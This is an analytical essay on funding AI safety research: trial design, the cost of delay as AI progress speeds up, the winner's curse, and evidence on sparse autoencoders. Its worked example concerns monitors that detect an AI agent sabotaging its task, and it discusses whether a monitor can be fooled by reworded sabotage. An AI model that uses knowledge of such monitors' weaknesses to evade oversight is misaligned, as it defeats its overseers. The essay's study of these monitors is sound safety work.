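Part of Resolution grew out of a much smaller, exploratory grant. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave a total of $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus. Regrantors are experts to whom Manifund gives a budget for grants of their own choosing. The team wanted to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training, an approach called developmental interpretability. Richardson explains in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that success meant finding out whether this approach was worth pursuing, not producing major results.

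Richardson thinks the answer was yes, but describes the review as "low-confidence hot takes" and admits to being poorly placed to judge the research. The team published many papers, received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and eventually merged into Resolution.

Manifund now cites the case in its fundraising. It calculates that its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regranting. This calculation treats a later grant as profit. The $160 million is money that Resolution will spend, and the calculated return would be the same even if the research achieved nothing.

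Even if every such success were valuable, one is too few to estimate how often they happen. If successes occur at random, exactly one from a $5.2 million programme is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 successes per programme of that size. The small grants could therefore be almost worthless or very good value for money.

The first grant wouldn't deserve all the credit either. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later money anyway, and says the main benefit was that the team could start several months sooner. One of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the team's leader and knew things about him that other funders didn't. The case suggests that a small grant can help create a candidate for a large one. It also shows that a small grant can depend as heavily on judgement about people as a large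 one does.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the value of the intervention the funder finally picks falls at a constant rate λ per year, and the trial delays everything by t years. A funder who picks A today gets 10. One who waits for the trial, if it is free, gets 12.48 × e^(−λt) on average. Waiting is better only while

λt < ln(12.48/10) = ln(1.248) ≈ 0.22

If value halves every two years, λ is about 0.35 and the trial is worthwhile only if it takes less than eight months. In general, the trial can take up to about a third of the time value takes to halve. The next table lists the longest worthwhile delays.

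| Value halves every | Free trial | Trial that uses 5% of the budget | Free trial that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 19 months | 15 months | 32 months |
| 3 years | 12 months | 9 months | 19 months |
| 2 years | 8 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 3 months | 6 months |

A one-year pilot study is a good idea in the first row, but in the last row it would be a mistake even if it were free and never wrong. The limits are also shorter if the gate makes hiring harder. For example, if B is worth only 20 with a gate, the eight-month limit falls to about four months.

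λ can be thought of as the chance that the work will arrive too late. If there is a constant 29 percent chance each year that AI systems become so powerful that further safety work no longer helps, the expected value of unfinished work halves every two years. But λ should also account for any benefits of waiting. Resolution chose to start in 2026 partly because AI systems had only just become able to make real progress on theory. By the same reasoning, a dollar might buy more research next year than it does now.

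### How fast the value may be falling

The best recent evidence on the pace of AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

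Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the growth rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this estimate mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI itself. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that it may not apply to complicated work without clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the argument.

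Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied. The change surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

If the value of safety work used to halve every two years, and that rate keeps pace with AI progress, then a doubling in the speed of progress means the value now halves every year. The limit for a free trial drops from eight months to four. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup, the limit is between just under three months and about six. Few exploratory grants can finish that quickly.

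But METR measured how fast capabilities improve, and an intervention may lose value faster or slower than that. A method for auditing this year's models could become useless when companies replace them, while a programme that trains researchers may lose little value. Short timelines also reduce the value of slow research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a member of that team writes that its work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks the same of most safety work. A funder who agrees should hesitate before committing a large sum to such research, even if it can decide quickly.

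The money may not last either. TNW points out that much of the expected new funding comes from shares in the companies whose models the grantees examine. If AI companies lost most of their value, safety budgets would shrink as well, which is a reason to commit money while it is available. But a commenter quoted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) suggests that funding would be worth much less after such a crash. Waiting would also do less harm if the crash slowed AI progress.

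### Learning without holding everything up

The calculation assumes that the money sits idle during the trial, but a funder can support its current favourite, A, in the meantime. Suppose it plans to spend its budget evenly over four years, value halves every two years, and B's trial takes one year and costs nothing. If the funder waits for the result before spending anything, it loses about 12 percent compared with backing A from the beginning. If it backs A during the trial and moves the remaining money to B if B passes, it gains about 15 percent.

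This works at any value of λ as long as the trial is cheap and the funder can move the later money, but not if A's team needs a four-year promise to hire anyone or B needs another year to build a team after passing its trial. A funder whose budget is growing has an easier option, which is to promise this year's money to A and use B's trial to decide how to spend next year's, which would have arrived later anyway.

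Another answer is to test several candidates at once. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied when the US Air Force should develop competing designs side by side. The case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small share of the full system's cost. Nelson also expected parallel work to be worthwhile when early stages could remove much of the uncertainty. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe the same strategy as continuing two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible.

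If the funder has three independent candidates like B, with the original payoffs, and tests them all at once, it has a 76 percent chance of seeing at least one pass, and the expected outcome rises from 12.48 to 14.97. If value halves every two years, the longest worthwhile delay rises from eight months to fourteen. If each trial also uses 5 percent of the budget, the longest worthwhile delay is a little over eight months, compared with six for a single trial. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to succeed. Both conditions are plausible for technical AI safety.

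Parallel trials do take more of grantmakers' time, and regranting is one way to find it. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund argues that many people will make better grants with their first $100,000 than a professional grantmaker will with their last $100,000. Resolution also runs several lines of research in parallel, but its own leaders decide which to drop, and Coefficient Giving can't move the money to an outside rival unless the grant allows it.

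Automated research could shorten the trial. The limit depends on λt, so if AI makes value fall twice as fast but also halves the trial's length, the limit stays the same. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that Anthropic must be finding better methods two to three times as fast as before to account for METR's overall doubling. If safety researchers got a similar boost, they could roughly keep up. But many of them have less computing power than the companies, and faster experiments don't speed up hiring.

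Designing the trial may also remain slow. METR's later study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested models on a wider range of research tasks, including designing new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automation therefore helps most where people have already built a good test.

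### What would settle the dispute

Funders could find out whether trials change decisions by asking grantmakers to write down their choice before each result arrives. If thirty trials hardly ever change that choice, supporters of early commitment are right that the trials waste time. When making a large grant, Coefficient Giving and Resolution could also write down what they expect each line of research to show by a certain date and how confident they are. Accurate forecasts would be evidence that judgement can replace a first stage.

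It is harder to learn how often a gate stops a good project, because the funder would have to continue a random sample of the projects that failed. With the error rates in the A-and-B example, about one in ten failed projects is based on a correct idea. If the funder continued twenty failed projects and could eventually tell which ideas were correct, it would find two on average, with a 13 percent chance of finding none.

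The rate at which value falls is easier to study, because researchers can test old methods on new models straight away. If 60 of 100 safety methods that worked on 2024 models still work on 2026 models, λ is about 0.26 a year, and a free trial like B's could take up to ten months. The funder would then have to add the chance that the work comes too late altogether. If that adds 10 percent a year, the limit falls to a little over seven months.

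## How to design a small grant so that its result separates the candidates

The more accurate a trial is, the longer it is worth waiting for its result. The funder can't slow AI down, but it can reduce the trial's error rate, mostly by deciding a few things before it pays anyone.

Suppose a funder is considering eight monitors, systems that watch an AI agent at work and raise an alarm if the agent tries to sabotage its task. The team behind each monitor gets an exploratory grant, and the best team may then get a $20 million scale-up grant.

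### Begin with the later decision

The funder should write down what it will decide after the trial, the date it will decide, and which result would change its mind. For the monitors, it might write that in June it will give the $20 million to the one that catches the most sabotage, as long as that monitor clearly beats the cheapest existing method, and that otherwise it will fund a different kind of project.

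Writing this down shows which trials can't affect the choice, like the weaker trial of B in the earlier example. A grantmaker can check for this in advance by asking a team how likely its trial would be to pass if the team's central idea were wrong. If the answer is "almost as likely as if it were right", the trial may produce a good paper, but it won't help anyone choose between the candidates.

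### Pick a test on which the predictions differ

The biophysicist John Platt recommended that scientists ask a similar question of every experiment, including their own, in a 1964 passage quoted in *But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?* (2016). In his full method, which he called strong inference, a scientist lists rival explanations, designs and runs an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, and repeats the process with those that remain.

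One experiment rarely rules out a safety method, because a good monitor can score badly by chance. Statisticians have a version of the idea that allows for this. Suppose a monitor did well in early tests, either because it detects the agent's intent or because it just reacts to suspicious wording. The funder could run any of three tests, each with about 100 cases, so that chance moves the result by around 5 percentage points.

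| Test | Catch rate if it detects intent | Catch rate if it reacts to wording | Uncertainty of each prediction | Squared gap | Squared gap, adjusted for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage worded as before | 90% | 90% | 5 points | 0 | 0 |
| The same sabotage, reworded | 85% | 55% | 5 points | 900 | 18 |
| Sabotage by a very different AI model | 90% | 50% | 25 points | 1,600 | 2.5 |

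The test in the top row is the easiest to run, but its result can't distinguish between the explanations. Schwaab et al. (2006) attribute the simplest rule for choosing among the other tests to Hunter and Reiner. The rule is to choose the test with the largest squared gap between predictions or, with more than two explanations, the largest sum of squared gaps across all pairs. Here, that would be the third test.

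But nobody is sure what either explanation implies for a very different model, so almost any result there would be compatible with both. Box and Hill dealt with this in 1967 by including the variance of the predictions. When the two predictions are equally uncertain, their criterion ranks tests by

(gap between predictions)² / (variance from chance + variance of each prediction)

This is 900 / (25 + 25) = 18 for the second test and 1,600 / (25 + 625), or about 2.5, for the third, so the funder should run the second test.

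With eight teams, the funder can ask each team to predict how all eight monitors will do on every proposed test. A test isn't worth paying for if every team expects to score 95 percent on it. The best tests are probably those that several teams each expect to win, because some of them have to be wrong. Teams can also nominate cases they think their rivals will miss, which is a cheap way to find hard cases.

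### The same tasks, the same budget and a strong baseline

If one team reports that its monitor caught 80 percent of sabotage on its own cases and another reports 60 percent on different ones, the first team may just have had easier cases. Every team should therefore test its monitor on the same cases, with the same AI agents, and at the same rate of false alarms, since a monitor that always raises the alarm catches everything. Computing budgets should also be equal, because a monitor that queries a large model ten times before each action might do worse than a simpler one given the same amount of computing.

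The baseline is as important as the candidates. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, 2025) noted that there were few known cases where interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, had beaten methods that use only its inputs and outputs. Eight interpretability teams could all beat a weak baseline and still offer nothing that a cheaper tool doesn't. The funder can guard against this by paying someone to improve the baseline with the same budget and effort that the teams put into their own methods.

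The same call offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and one of its 21 research areas was benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods on standard tasks. A grant to build a benchmark does not directly reduce risk, but the funder can use the benchmark for every later grant in the area.

### Who keeps the score, and when the pass mark is set

A team that scores its own work can overstate its results without cheating. Suppose it tries twenty versions of its monitor on the same 100 cases, and none is really better than the baseline, which scores 50 percent. Chance moves each score by about 5 points. If those errors are independent, the best version will score about 59 percent on average, and the team will report that in good faith. Versions of one monitor tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but choosing the best score still biases the result upward.

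The grantmaker can fix this by having an outsider withhold some test cases from the teams, run each team's final version on them once, and report the score. IARPA's forecasting tournament had an independent evaluator for the same reason. Hiring an evaluator costs money, but one can serve all eight teams, and the grantmaker no longer has to interpret eight reports written in different ways.

The pass mark also has to come before the results. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck on one measure, and the team may choose the best of five independent measures afterwards, its chance of passing by luck is

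1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent

If a good monitor passes each measure 80 percent of the time, counting a pass on any of several measures lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass from 16 to about 4.4. The funder should therefore specify one main measure for the gate, the passing score, the date and what happens in each case, including a near miss. Other measures can still help decide what to study next.

### Why the first few cases can be worth nothing

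Small grants often pay for only a few test cases. Suppose one of the monitors is project B from the earlier example. It catches 60 percent of sabotage if its idea is right and 50 percent, the known baseline rate, if the idea is wrong. Testing it on one case is then the weak trial from before, where a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the result can't change the choice. The next table shows the value of longer trials, with the same payoffs and a prior of 0.3.

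| Independent cases | Value of the trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.94 |
| 200 | 3.73 |
| 400 | 4.28 |
| No limit | 4.50 |

A more sceptical funder needs many more cases before the trial has any value. A funder who gives B a 5 percent chance needs a likelihood ratio of about 10 to switch, and even 12 successes in a row give only 8.9, so a 12-case trial could not change that funder's decision.

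Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984, and *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions. The unknown has finitely many possible values, and the trial has finitely many possible results. The probabilities of those results change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. With almost no information, the funder would do almost the same thing after every result. Under these conditions, the first small amount of information adds no value, so if more information is useful at all, its value must grow at an increasing rate for a while. People who have to pay for information will tend to buy a lot of it or none.

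The theorem has important exceptions. One is when A and B are equally good, which happens if the funder's prior on B is 8/23. Even one case is then worth 0.52 units, because any result makes one option better than the other. Another is a test that is occasionally conclusive. Suppose a trial has a 1 percent chance of producing unmistakable proof if B's idea is right, and otherwise shows nothing. It is worth 0.3 × 0.01 × 15 = 0.045 units. That is small, but it's more than the single ordinary case is worth, even though the ordinary case carries slightly more information by the usual statistical measure, the expected fall in entropy.

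Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, generalized this exception. If the funder can choose the best possible test at each level of information, the smallest amount of information has positive value, and returns then diminish or stay constant. If it gets the worst possible test, the first bit of information is worthless for almost every prior. The result depends on measuring information by how far it moves beliefs on average, a common measure but not the only one. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a property of the test alone that guarantees its first bit of information is worthless to every decision maker. If a test lacks that property, a tiny amount of information helps with at least one decision.

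Chade and Schlee point out that several well-known models measure information by sample size and don't have the worthless first step, but they also construct one in which every extra observation is worth more than the last. The value of an extra observation can't keep rising when the funder has a fixed list of options and finitely many possibilities to tell apart. Moscarini and Smith (2002) showed in *The Law of Large Demand for Information* that this value eventually falls exponentially. In the table, the last 200 cases add less than the first ten.

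A funder with $1 million has reason to be wary of twenty unrelated $50,000 trials. Each takes grantmakers' time, and some will have too few cases to change the funder's decision. If that time is worth half a unit of benefit, the trial of B needs at least six cases to be worth running. Twenty small grants make more sense if they all use the same test, so that the funder can pool the results, or if each has a small chance of producing an unmistakable result.

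If someone else will publish an independent second case for free, the funder's own first case is no longer worthless, because two successes together would change the choice. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* similarly concludes that the promise of free information later can make it worthwhile to gather more now, provided the options aren't exactly tied.

### How many cases are enough

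Usually the funder has to measure the baseline's success rate as well, which takes more cases. The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, gives the number needed for each method:

n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants a and b depend on the error rates the funder will accept. The constant a is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of passing a method that is no better than the baseline, and 0.842 for a 20 percent chance. The constant b is 0.842 for an 80 percent chance of passing a method that is better by the stated amount.

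| True success rates | Cases per method, 5% false passes | Cases per method, 20% false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 1,233 | 565 |
| 60% and 50% | 305 | 140 |
| 70% and 50% | 74 | 34 |
| 80% and 50% | 31 | 14 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A small grant can therefore fund a trial that detects a large improvement or rules one out, but the trial can't reliably rank eight monitors that are a few points apart. If a trial has 31 cases per method and the true rates are 60 and 50 percent, the better monitor will usually fail to pass, and the funder shouldn't treat that as evidence that it doesn't work.

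The 5 percent standard is a scientific convention, and a funder needn't follow it. In the A-and-B example, the trial with 20 percent false passes is worth 2.48 units. Reducing false passes to 5 percent raises the value to 3.32, about a third more, but requires more than twice as many cases. The larger trial needs 610 cases, which cost $12,200 in total if each takes $20 of computing, and at that price the extra value is worth buying. If each case needs $400 of an expert's time, the total is $244,000, and the smaller trial may be the better choice.

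Testing both methods on the same cases can save money. Suppose only the monitor catches the sabotage in 20 percent of cases, only the baseline catches it in 10 percent, and they agree on the other 70 percent. About 184 shared cases would then compare the methods as reliably as 305 separate cases for each method, because cases where they agree add no noise to the comparison.

The opposite danger is counting near-copies as separate cases. Someone might reach 305 by writing about thirty scenarios and making ten variations of each. If results for variations of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of cases is

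305 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

which isn't enough to detect even a 20-point difference at the stricter standard. It is usually better to write more scenarios than to vary the ones already written.

### The winner's disappointment

Even after a fair contest, the funder should expect the winner to do worse than its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens when a decision maker picks the highest of several estimates that contain errors, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the candidate that is truly best. That candidate's score is right on average, and no other candidate has a higher true value. So the winner's average score is at least its average true value, and when scores are noisy it is nearly always higher.

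The more candidates there are, the more the funder overestimates the winner. If all the candidates are equally good, the overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three candidates, 1.43 with eight, and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the candidates really differ. With three candidates spaced one standard deviation of the noise apart, the overestimate is 0.54 and the funder picks the best one 73 percent of the time. With twice that spacing, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the funder picks the best one 92 percent of the time. These numbers come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper gave the last two overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05, which is much too low.

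Suppose the true values of eight monitors and the errors in their scores are both normally distributed. The next table gives all quantities in standard deviations of the true values. The monitor with the highest true value is 1.4 standard deviations above average.

| Size of the noise | How far above average the winner appears | How far above average it really is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
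| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

The noisier a trial is, the larger the winner's lead tends to look. A funder who sees one candidate far ahead after a small, noisy trial should expect most of that lead to disappear with further testing.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate. In this case that means pulling every score towards the average:

expected true lead = observed lead × (true variance) / (true variance + noise variance)

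This correction halves the winner's lead over the average when noise and true differences contribute equally to the variance in scores. Suppose the eight monitors average 54 percent, the winner scores 64, and the scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, which is a variance of 49. With 100 cases each, chance accounts for about 25 of that variance, leaving about 24 for true differences between monitors. The best estimate for the winner is then 54 + 10 × 24/49, or about 59 percent. If the scale-up grant only makes sense for a monitor that catches at least 60 percent, the winner qualifies on its raw score but not on its corrected score.

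The correction can change the candidates' order only if they were tested on different numbers of cases. In units of the true spread, a monitor that leads by 2 with a noise of 1 has an expected true lead of 1. A monitor that leads by 1.5 with a noise of 0.5, because it was tested on four times as many cases, has an expected true lead of 1.2 and is the better choice.

The remedy needs a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the funder would get one. Eight scores give only a rough estimate of the true variance. A normal prior could also shrink a real breakthrough too far if the true values have a fat tail. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a more flexible version for randomised tests that gives each effect its own variance, so a result far outside the usual range can keep more of its lead. Ben-Haim prefers to avoid priors and ask how wrong the scores could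 be before a choice falls below some minimum. If the funder needs a true lead of at least 0.5, the first monitor's score can be wrong by 1.5 times its noise and the second's by twice its noise, so the second is again safer, but the first is safer if the required lead is 1.2.

A simpler precaution is to test the winner again on fresh cases before making the large grant. The new score didn't affect the selection, so it is right on average. Testing every candidate on the same cases also helps a little, because if the cases happen to be too easy, every score rises together and the order stays the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each with an even chance of looking better or worse than it is. If the errors are independent, the chosen option looks too good 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if both errors always go in the same direction.

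### Sixty alignment grants and no common test

The Alignment Project is a large example of exploratory funding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started it in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its pages differ on whether £27 million was the amount available or the amount awarded. If the full amount was awarded, the average grant was about £450,000. The institute's page *The Alignment Project* gives a grant range of £50,000 to £1 million.

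Reviewers judged the first short applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their plans with an assigned researcher, and a panel that excluded those researchers then assessed the full proposals. This selection was careful, but a proposal's score is also a noisy estimate. If the reviewers' errors were as large as the real differences between proposals, the top 60 of 800 would look about 2.7 standard deviations better than average but actually be about 1.3 better.

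The projects have little in common. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Stanford's management science and engineering department lists two more projects, one that models mathematically how training could produce a dangerous AI system and one that studies what data is needed to capture people's honest preferences.

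Each grantee can use its award to answer its own question. The Stanford physicists can find out whether their method still works at a larger scale, and LawZero can find out whether its checker catches bad hypotheses. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute pays grantees monthly after they report on milestones, and checks at the end whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 a project, pays in the same way, according to the institute's *Grants*.

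These checks protect public money, but they don't help a funder choose among the projects. If 50 of the 60 achieve their agreed outcomes, the funder can't rank those 50, because a team that promised something easy will look as good as one that managed something hard. The programme may not have needed a ranking, since it also aims to bring mathematicians, economists and others into the field. There is also no obvious next decision that a ranking would inform, since the institute first said a second round would open in summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

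Another funder could still compare some of the projects it is considering scaling. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and the other is to design systems that don't try. For the first goal, the funder could test every project on the same hidden set of sabotage attempts, with the same false alarm rate and computing budget. For the second, each team could train copies of the same small model, and an outsider could count how often each copy breaks a rule in situations the teams haven't seen. Neither test would work for theoretical projects until they produced a method to try.

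This need not be expensive. Suppose eight of the 60 projects produce monitors. Testing them and a baseline on 305 cases each takes 2,745 runs. At £50 a run, that costs about £137,000, or half a percent of £27 million. Writing the cases and organising the contest could easily cost more than the runs, but the institute already gives grantees computing time and the help of expert researchers, so it has much of what it would need. It is harder to know whether a high score on such a test would mean much for future AI systems.

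### When the candidates share no measure

No shared test can compare a monitor with a campaign for an AI liability law. Funders can gather some evidence on such choices in at least three ways, but each is considerably weaker than a shared test would be.

The most familiar design gives each project a dated milestone. For example, a monitor must beat its baseline by June, or a legislator must introduce a bill by then. Milestones add little to a grant's cost and show whether a team can deliver. But they measure each project against its own promises rather than against the other candidates, and a legislator may introduce the bill because of an election unrelated to the grantee's work.

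Forecasts can make milestones more informative. Before the grant starts, the funder asks several people outside the project how likely each milestone is. If they all expect it, reaching it can't say much, because Bayes' rule sets a limit:

probability that the idea is right after a success ≤ prior probability / forecast probability of success

If the prior is 0.3 and forecasters give a milestone a 90 percent chance of success, success can raise the probability to at most 0.33. In the A-and-B example, the funder needs about 0.35 to switch to B, so a milestone with a forecast above 86 percent can't change that decision. The funder can work this out before spending anything. A less expected success can raise the probability further, though it may still reflect good luck or poor forecasters.

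Forecasters can also estimate what each project would achieve with a large grant by answering a question that applies to both, such as whether a major AI company would change its practice by 2028 because of the work. These estimates are closer to what the funder wants to know, but the funder will never learn the answer for the project it doesn't fund, and people may disagree about why a company changed. The forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve within months is only a rough guide to their accuracy on this one.

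The last option is to show experts short accounts of two projects, in the same format and with names removed, and ask which deserves the next $10 million. The experts should include people from both fields and some from neither, because specialists tend to value their own kind of work. Hiding names works poorly in a field this small, where a reader may recognise a project from its first paragraph. There may also be too few experts. If experts in general would prefer one project 80 percent of the time, about 15 independent judgements are enough to show it, by the same standards as the 305 cases. If they would prefer it only 60 percent of the time, it takes about 153, and there may not be that many people who understand both projects.

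A funder can at least test its panel's judgment by including, among the new projects, accounts of older ones whose results are known, written only from what people knew at the start. If the panel can't pick out the older projects that succeeded, the funder shouldn't use its opinion of the new ones to allocate $10 million.

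## Whether today's safety measures predict what works at scale

A fair test shows which method does best on that test, but the funder wants to know which one will reduce risk in AI systems larger than today's. The funder therefore has to rely on a proxy, a result that a small trial can measure and that stands in for that benefit.

More test cases can't make up for a poor proxy. Suppose that in the A-and-B example, B's trial is large enough to show for certain whether B works on small models. If B's idea is right, B works on small models with probability 0.9. If the idea is wrong, B still works on small models half the time and then fails on large ones. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and the trial is worth 1.25 units, compared with 4.50 for a trial that reveals whether the idea is right. If wrong ideas work on small models three quarters of the time, the ratio drops to 1.2.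 That is below the 1.24 needed to change the funder's choice, so the trial is worth nothing however many cases it has.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real safety methods, but some recent studies show how proxies can succeed or fail.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person would recognise. Interpretability researchers put a lot of effort into the technique, hoping it would let them read and control what goes on inside a model.

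*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The study was partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The detection task tested whether a method could recognise that a passage contained a concept. The score was the probability that the method rated a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The steering task tested whether a method could make the model work the concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero.

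The table averages the results over the two layers that Wu and colleagues tested in each model.

| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection, 2B model | Detection, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking in plain words) | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.916 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.959 | 0.918 |
| Difference in average activity | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.947 | 0.938 |
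| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.745 | 0.645 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.943 | 0.938 |

Prompting was the best way to steer both models, and it costs almost nothing. Choosing features with labelled examples nearly closed the sparse autoencoders' gap in detection but did not improve their steering. Linear probes were excellent at detection but almost useless for steering. A funder who wanted to control models but chose methods by their detection results would have backed the wrong ones.

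The same data give a small check on whether a test on one model predicts results on a larger one. The eleven steering methods run on both models rank in the same order on each. In detection, prompting rises from seventh on the smaller model to first on the larger one, and ReFT-r1 falls from first to fourth, though the top seven scores are so close that picking the wrong method makes little difference. The gaps between methods are less stable than the steering ranks. Prompting leads ReFT-r1 in steering by 0.14 on the smaller model and 0.56 on the larger one, because prompting improved far more with the larger model. Both models belong to the same family and are tiny by current standards, so these results are only mild encouragement for testing on small models.

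At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' messages, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They expected a classifier using only a few sparse autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar cases, but it did worse than a linear probe. The features helped the team find misleading patterns in its data, but removing those patterns may have improved the probe as well.

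Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no consistent gain from adding sparse autoencoders to baseline methods. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that promising results misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard on the baseline. They also warn that reconstruction loss, a standard measure of how accurately a sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's activity, may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks. Newer designs had improved on that measure, and a team could easily have presented the improvement to a funder as evidence of progress.

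The DeepMind team decided to work less on sparse autoencoders for now. An exploratory grant should inform this kind of choice, and the test was useful because it compared the technique with an alternative that needs few resources, on a task people cared about. Later evidence supports the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features, and the sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them.

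### The reply that these were the wrong tests

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a probe. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. In an example Marks had worked on, researchers removed gender cues from a classifier that guesses people's occupations, without using any labelled data on gender. But simply deleting gendered words also worked well there, and Marks accepted that this weakened the case.

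Losing the contest is weak evidence against a method if a useful method would probably have lost too. Suppose a useful sparse autoencoder has a 40 percent chance of winning such a contest and a useless one has a 10 percent chance. One loss has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and lowers the probability that the autoencoder is useful from 50 percent to 40 percent. Three independent losses lower it to 23 percent. A DeepMind researcher defended the decision similarly, saying that it rested on several failed applications and on known defects in the technique, and that the few successes were in niche or contrived settings. Marks thought some of these failures should count against interpretability in general. A funder who agreed would move money out of the whole field, a bigger step than switching to a neighbouring method.

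Another researcher in the exchange thought the tests might have come too early. Simple methods can answer many questions about today's models, but they may stop working on future ones. Tests on current models can't refute this argument, so a funder persuaded by it should ask what result on what future model would count against the method. Marks was less patient and argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, a rough version should be useful already.

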